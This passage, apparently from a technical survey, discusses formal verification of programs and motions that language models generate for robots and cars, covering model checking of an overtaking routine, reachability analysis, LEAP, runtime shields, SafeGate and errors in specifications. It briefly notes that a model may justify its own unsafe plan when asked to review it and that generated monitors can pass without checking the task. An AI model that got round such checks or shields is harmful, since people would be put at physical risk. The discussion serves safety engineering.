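Programs that pass verification can serve as training data. Less than five minutes of training on 100 examples raised the share of GPT-4o-mini's driving programs that satisfied each of three rules to nearly 100%. Putting one good example in the prompt worked about as well. Earlier, Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback*, raised the share of driving rules that Llama 2's plans satisfied from 60% to 90%. Their check assumed that every action succeeds. A high pass rate also doesn't show that the robot does its job, because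 a robot that never moves satisfies the pedestrian rule.

### Checking the overtaking program

The five-stage program converts neatly into an automaton:

| State | Stays there while | Then |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Wait in the home lane | There is no gap on the left | Sets the left lane as the target and enters state 2 |
| 2. Move left | The car isn't in the left lane | Enters state 3 |
| 3. Pass | The slow car isn't safely behind | Enters state 4 |
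| 4. Wait in the left lane | There is no gap on the right | Sets the home lane as the target and enters state 5 |
| 5. Move right | The car isn't in the home lane | Ends |

The five tests have 32 combinations of true and false. With six states, including the end, this gives 192 situations, few enough for a model checker to examine them all.

One sensible rule is never to command a lane change unless the gap test is true. The program satisfies this rule because it commands a lane change only on leaving state 1 or 4, and it can leave those states only when the test is true. No `yield` separates the test from the command, so both happen in the same tick.

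Suppose a model adds three seconds of indicating (60 ticks at 20 ticks a second) before the car moves left. If it puts the delay after the gap test, the rule no longer holds. In one counterexample, the gap is free at tick 1, a motorcycle fills it at tick 30, and the program still commands the lane change at tick 61. Every line looks reasonable, so a reader could easily miss the problem. Testing the gap again after the delay fixes it.

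The original program would still fail a stricter rule that the car must stop moving left if the gap closes, because state 2 doesn't test the gap.

The program also breaks the rule that the manoeuvre eventually ends, written F(end), because the gap on the left may never open, leaving the program in state 1 forever. A timeout of 600 ticks for each state would guarantee that the program ends within 3,000 ticks, or 150 seconds, but not that the car has completed the manoeuvre. If state 4 times out, the car is still in the left lane, and if state 2 does, it may be straddling two lanes, so each timeout needs its own recovery manoeuvre. Proving that the car returns to its home lane requires assuming that other drivers will eventually leave room.

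### A correct proof with a faulty gap test

The proof about lane changes treats `is_safe_enter` as a value that is true or false. On a real car, this function depends on sensors and is sometimes wrong. Suppose it reports a gap that isn't there once in every 1,000 checks. If the program checks 100 times while the lane is occupied, which takes five seconds, the chance of at least one false go-ahead is

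1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ = 9.5%

if the errors are independent. The program still obeys the rule, because it commands a lane change only when the test returns true.

If errors were independent, requiring three positive results in a row would reduce the chance of a false go-ahead to about one in ten million. But real errors tend to persist. If the same number of errors came in bursts of ten consecutive checks, perhaps because spray hides a car, the chance of a false go-ahead would be only about 1% with one required positive result, and requiring three would hardly reduce it. To decide how many to require, engineers need measurements of how the sensor fails, which the program's text doesn't contain.

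### Proofs about motion

Reachability analysis can show whether a car will hit a lorry, which an automaton can't do because it contains no distances. The analysis calculates every position the machine could reach, given limits on its starting state and on what may happen, and checks whether any of them overlaps an obstacle.

Suppose a car travels at 29 to 31 metres per second and may accelerate by up to 1 metre per second squared or brake by up to 2. After two seconds, it will have moved between 54 and 64 metres. A lorry 25 metres ahead travels at 22 metres per second or more and may brake by up to 6, so its rear could be only 57 metres from the car's starting point. The ranges overlap, so the analysis can't rule out a collision. If the starting gap is more than 32 metres, the analysis can rule one out for at least those two seconds. The proof no longer applies if the lorry can brake harder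 than assumed.

*Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis* (2025) proposes reachability analysis for robots controlled by language models, because earlier systems relied on testing or checking afterwards.

*LEAP* (Fan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) checks planned motions with Lean, a programming language that can also verify mathematical proofs. The language model writes a description of the valid actions rather than a procedure. This description includes the goal, the robot's limits and laws of physics from a shared library. A solver then searches for an action that fits the description, and a verifier checks that action before the robot moves.

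Uncertain quantities enter as ranges, and a certified action must work for every value in them. For two gripper pads to hold a cup by friction, for instance,

2μN ≥ mg

where μ is the friction coefficient, N the force of each pad, m the cup's mass and g the acceleration due to gravity. If the mass is between 0.32 and 0.40 kilograms and μ is between 0.4 and 0.5, the worst case needs a force of 4.9 newtons. A force of 4.5 newtons would be enough for the middle values, but the verifier wouldn't certify it.

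In one demonstration, filling a cup with water doubled its estimated mass. The verifier then rejected a grasp by the rim and accepted one from the side. The robot lifted the cup, but an operator had set the lift height and gripper opening, which the verifier had not checked.

Fan and colleagues list what a certificate does not rule out: the true scene may lie outside the assumed ranges, the robot may not follow its commands exactly, a rule may not hold between the points checked, and contact may not follow the chosen laws. On RoboDojo, the system ran only plans that Lean had certified and succeeded in 73.8% of episodes. Some of the failures may be episodes in which it found no plan to certify, because the scoring counts those as failures.

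On 200 LIBERO-PRO task instances, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 48.0% when it controlled the gripper directly. With LEAP, it succeeded in 61.5% when it could act only once and in 95.0% when it could observe the result and replan. Replanning therefore added more than checking the first plan did. LEAP verifies individual motions rather than long programs with loops, so it doesn't show whether a manoeuvre such as overtaking is safe from start to finish.

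The same check works on motions from other sources. People made 30 recorded attempts at three tasks by remote control, half of them successful, and LEAP predicted every outcome correctly. GPT-6 Astra got two right. Guessing would get about 15 right, so this score is suspiciously low and a poor baseline.

### Runtime shields

Engineers can also leave the generated program unverified and put a small verified layer, called a runtime shield, beneath it. The shield checks each command just before it takes effect and blocks or replaces unsafe ones. For overtaking, it could block any lane change while the gap test is false. That rule would hold for any program the model writes, even in unrestricted Python, as long as the program can't bypass the shield. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety could supply a similar rule for following distances.

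A shield can't make a program finish its task, and a shield that blocks every command is safe but useless. It also needs a safe alternative to the command it blocks. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) presents SafeGate, which halts a robot as soon as it breaks a condition and rejects all later actions. This may be right for a household robot, but a car that halts immediately in the left lane of a motorway could cause an accident.

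SafeGate screens each command before the model writes any code. A language model lists the possible hazards, and software matches them with templates written by people. Fixed rules then determine whether the command is accepted, rejected or held until more information is provided. For accepted commands, the templates provide conditions that must always hold, conditions for particular actions and reasons to stop. The Z3 solver, a program that tests whether logical conditions can all hold together, helps check the plan against them.

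Obi and colleagues tested the first part on 230 commands. SELP and RoboGuard are earlier systems that rely on explicit rules.

| System | Safe commands accepted | Unsafe commands accepted |
|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% |
| SELP | 85.5% | 26% |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39% |
| GPT-4o with a prompt | 51.8% | 0% |

SafeGate accepted none of the 100 unsafe commands, but with a sample of that size its true acceptance rate could still be as high as about 3%. It asked for clarification on only 28.3% of the ambiguous commands, compared with 91.3% for GPT-4o. The table doesn't measure how well the plan check or the shield works. Obi and colleagues tried those on a real robot but report no success rates.

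### Who writes the specification?

Obi and colleagues object that checking plans against rules only "catches what the researcher or engineer thought to check for". SafeGate reduces this problem by requesting human input when a hazard matches none of its templates, but the language model must first detect the hazard.

Experts can also write the wrong rule. One of the three driving rules in Yang and colleagues' 2024 paper is

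G(¬(pedestrian ∨ car ∨ ¬stop sign) → X ¬stop)

The part before the arrow is true when there is a stop sign and no pedestrian or car, so the printed rule forbids the robot to stop at a stop sign on an empty road. The researchers probably meant that it shouldn't stop without a reason, and the extra "not" before "stop sign" may be a misprint. A model checker would still enforce the rule as printed.

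In *Towards Reliable Code-as-Policies* (Ahn, Choi and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o-mini writes first the specification and then the program, and Z3 checks whether they agree. The system then scores each skill in the program much as SayCan does, multiplying a small language model's estimate of the skill's plausibility by the skill's feasibility. Feasibility is 1 if a conventional planner can find a plan that includes the skill and 0 otherwise. If the score is too low, the system writes a short program to gather missing information, such as whether a drawer is locked. This new program goes through the same checks.

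On a real arm with incomplete information, success rose from 10.6% with ordinary Code as Policies to 57.5%, and irreversible actions fell from 53 to 7. The solver seems to account for little of this improvement. In simulated tasks with incomplete information, Code as Policies averaged 23% success, compared with 25% when a solver check was added and 63% for the full system, which also searches for missing information.

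A solver can't correct a misunderstanding that affects both the specification and the code. If GPT-4o-mini takes "the cup by the sink" to mean the wrong cup, it will probably make the same mistake in both, and the code will match the specification. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* warns that a model that writes an unsafe plan may also justify it when asked to review it. According to *No Free Checker* (2026), Code-as-Monitor tests whether its generated monitoring code runs, but not whether the code checks what the task requires. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes a case study in which GPT-5 usually wrote formal models with correct syntax, but whether their meaning was accurate remained an open question.

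More people could write specifications if the rules were in plain language. *RepV* (Yang, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) has a language model judge whether a plan follows such a rule, and trains a small network to predict when that judgement is wrong. The combined verdict agreed with a model checker in at least 95% of cases on driving tasks and at least 90% for a legged robot and a drone. The advantage over the model checker is that nobody has to translate each new rule into logic. Speed is not a reason to replace the model checker, which took less than 0.1 seconds per plan. An error rate of 5 to 10% is acceptable for choosing training examples, but high for a check that is supposed to stop a car from hitting someone.

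### Neural networks and road-vehicle standards

Engineers can verify neural networks too, by calculating limits on a network's output for a range of inputs. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) surveys such methods, along with ways to train networks to follow temporal-logic rules. Exact proofs become difficult as networks grow, because many networks contain units that are either on or off, and 300 such units have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Good tools can rule out most of these without checking each one. For a VLA with billions of parameters, even stating a rule about pedestrians is hard, because nobody can list all the camera images that show one.

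A program's explicit stages and tests make it easier to verify. However, a function it calls, such as `is_safe_enter`, may contain a neural network, and the hard part of the proof is then verifying that function. A shield can also sit beneath a VLA, so shielding gives programs no special advantage.

Safety standards for cars separate the two kinds of problem in the overtaking example. ISO 26262 covers hazards from faults, such as a program that changes lane without testing the gap. It requires stricter development and testing when the harm is more severe, more likely, or harder for the driver to prevent. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the design isn't good enough, such as a gap test that misses a motorcycle in heavy rain. The automaton proof is useful evidence about whether the program tests the gap before changing lane, but not about whether the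 test will detect the motorcycle.

*Survey of GenAI for Automotive Software Development* (Petrovic, Zolfaghari and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers use language models to write software for cars. A single car can have hundreds of thousands of requirements. Developers often have a model turn these into a formal description first, because they can check it for completeness and consistency before generating code. They may then test the code in simulation and check it against MISRA C, a set of rules that restricts the C language, for example by forbidding functions that call themselves. A human expert usually reviews the results.

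Unlike a fixed program, one that a model has just written for a passenger can't go through this process. The manufacturer would instead have to show that the layer beneath the program keeps the car safe whatever the program does, including when the program stops halfway through a lane change.
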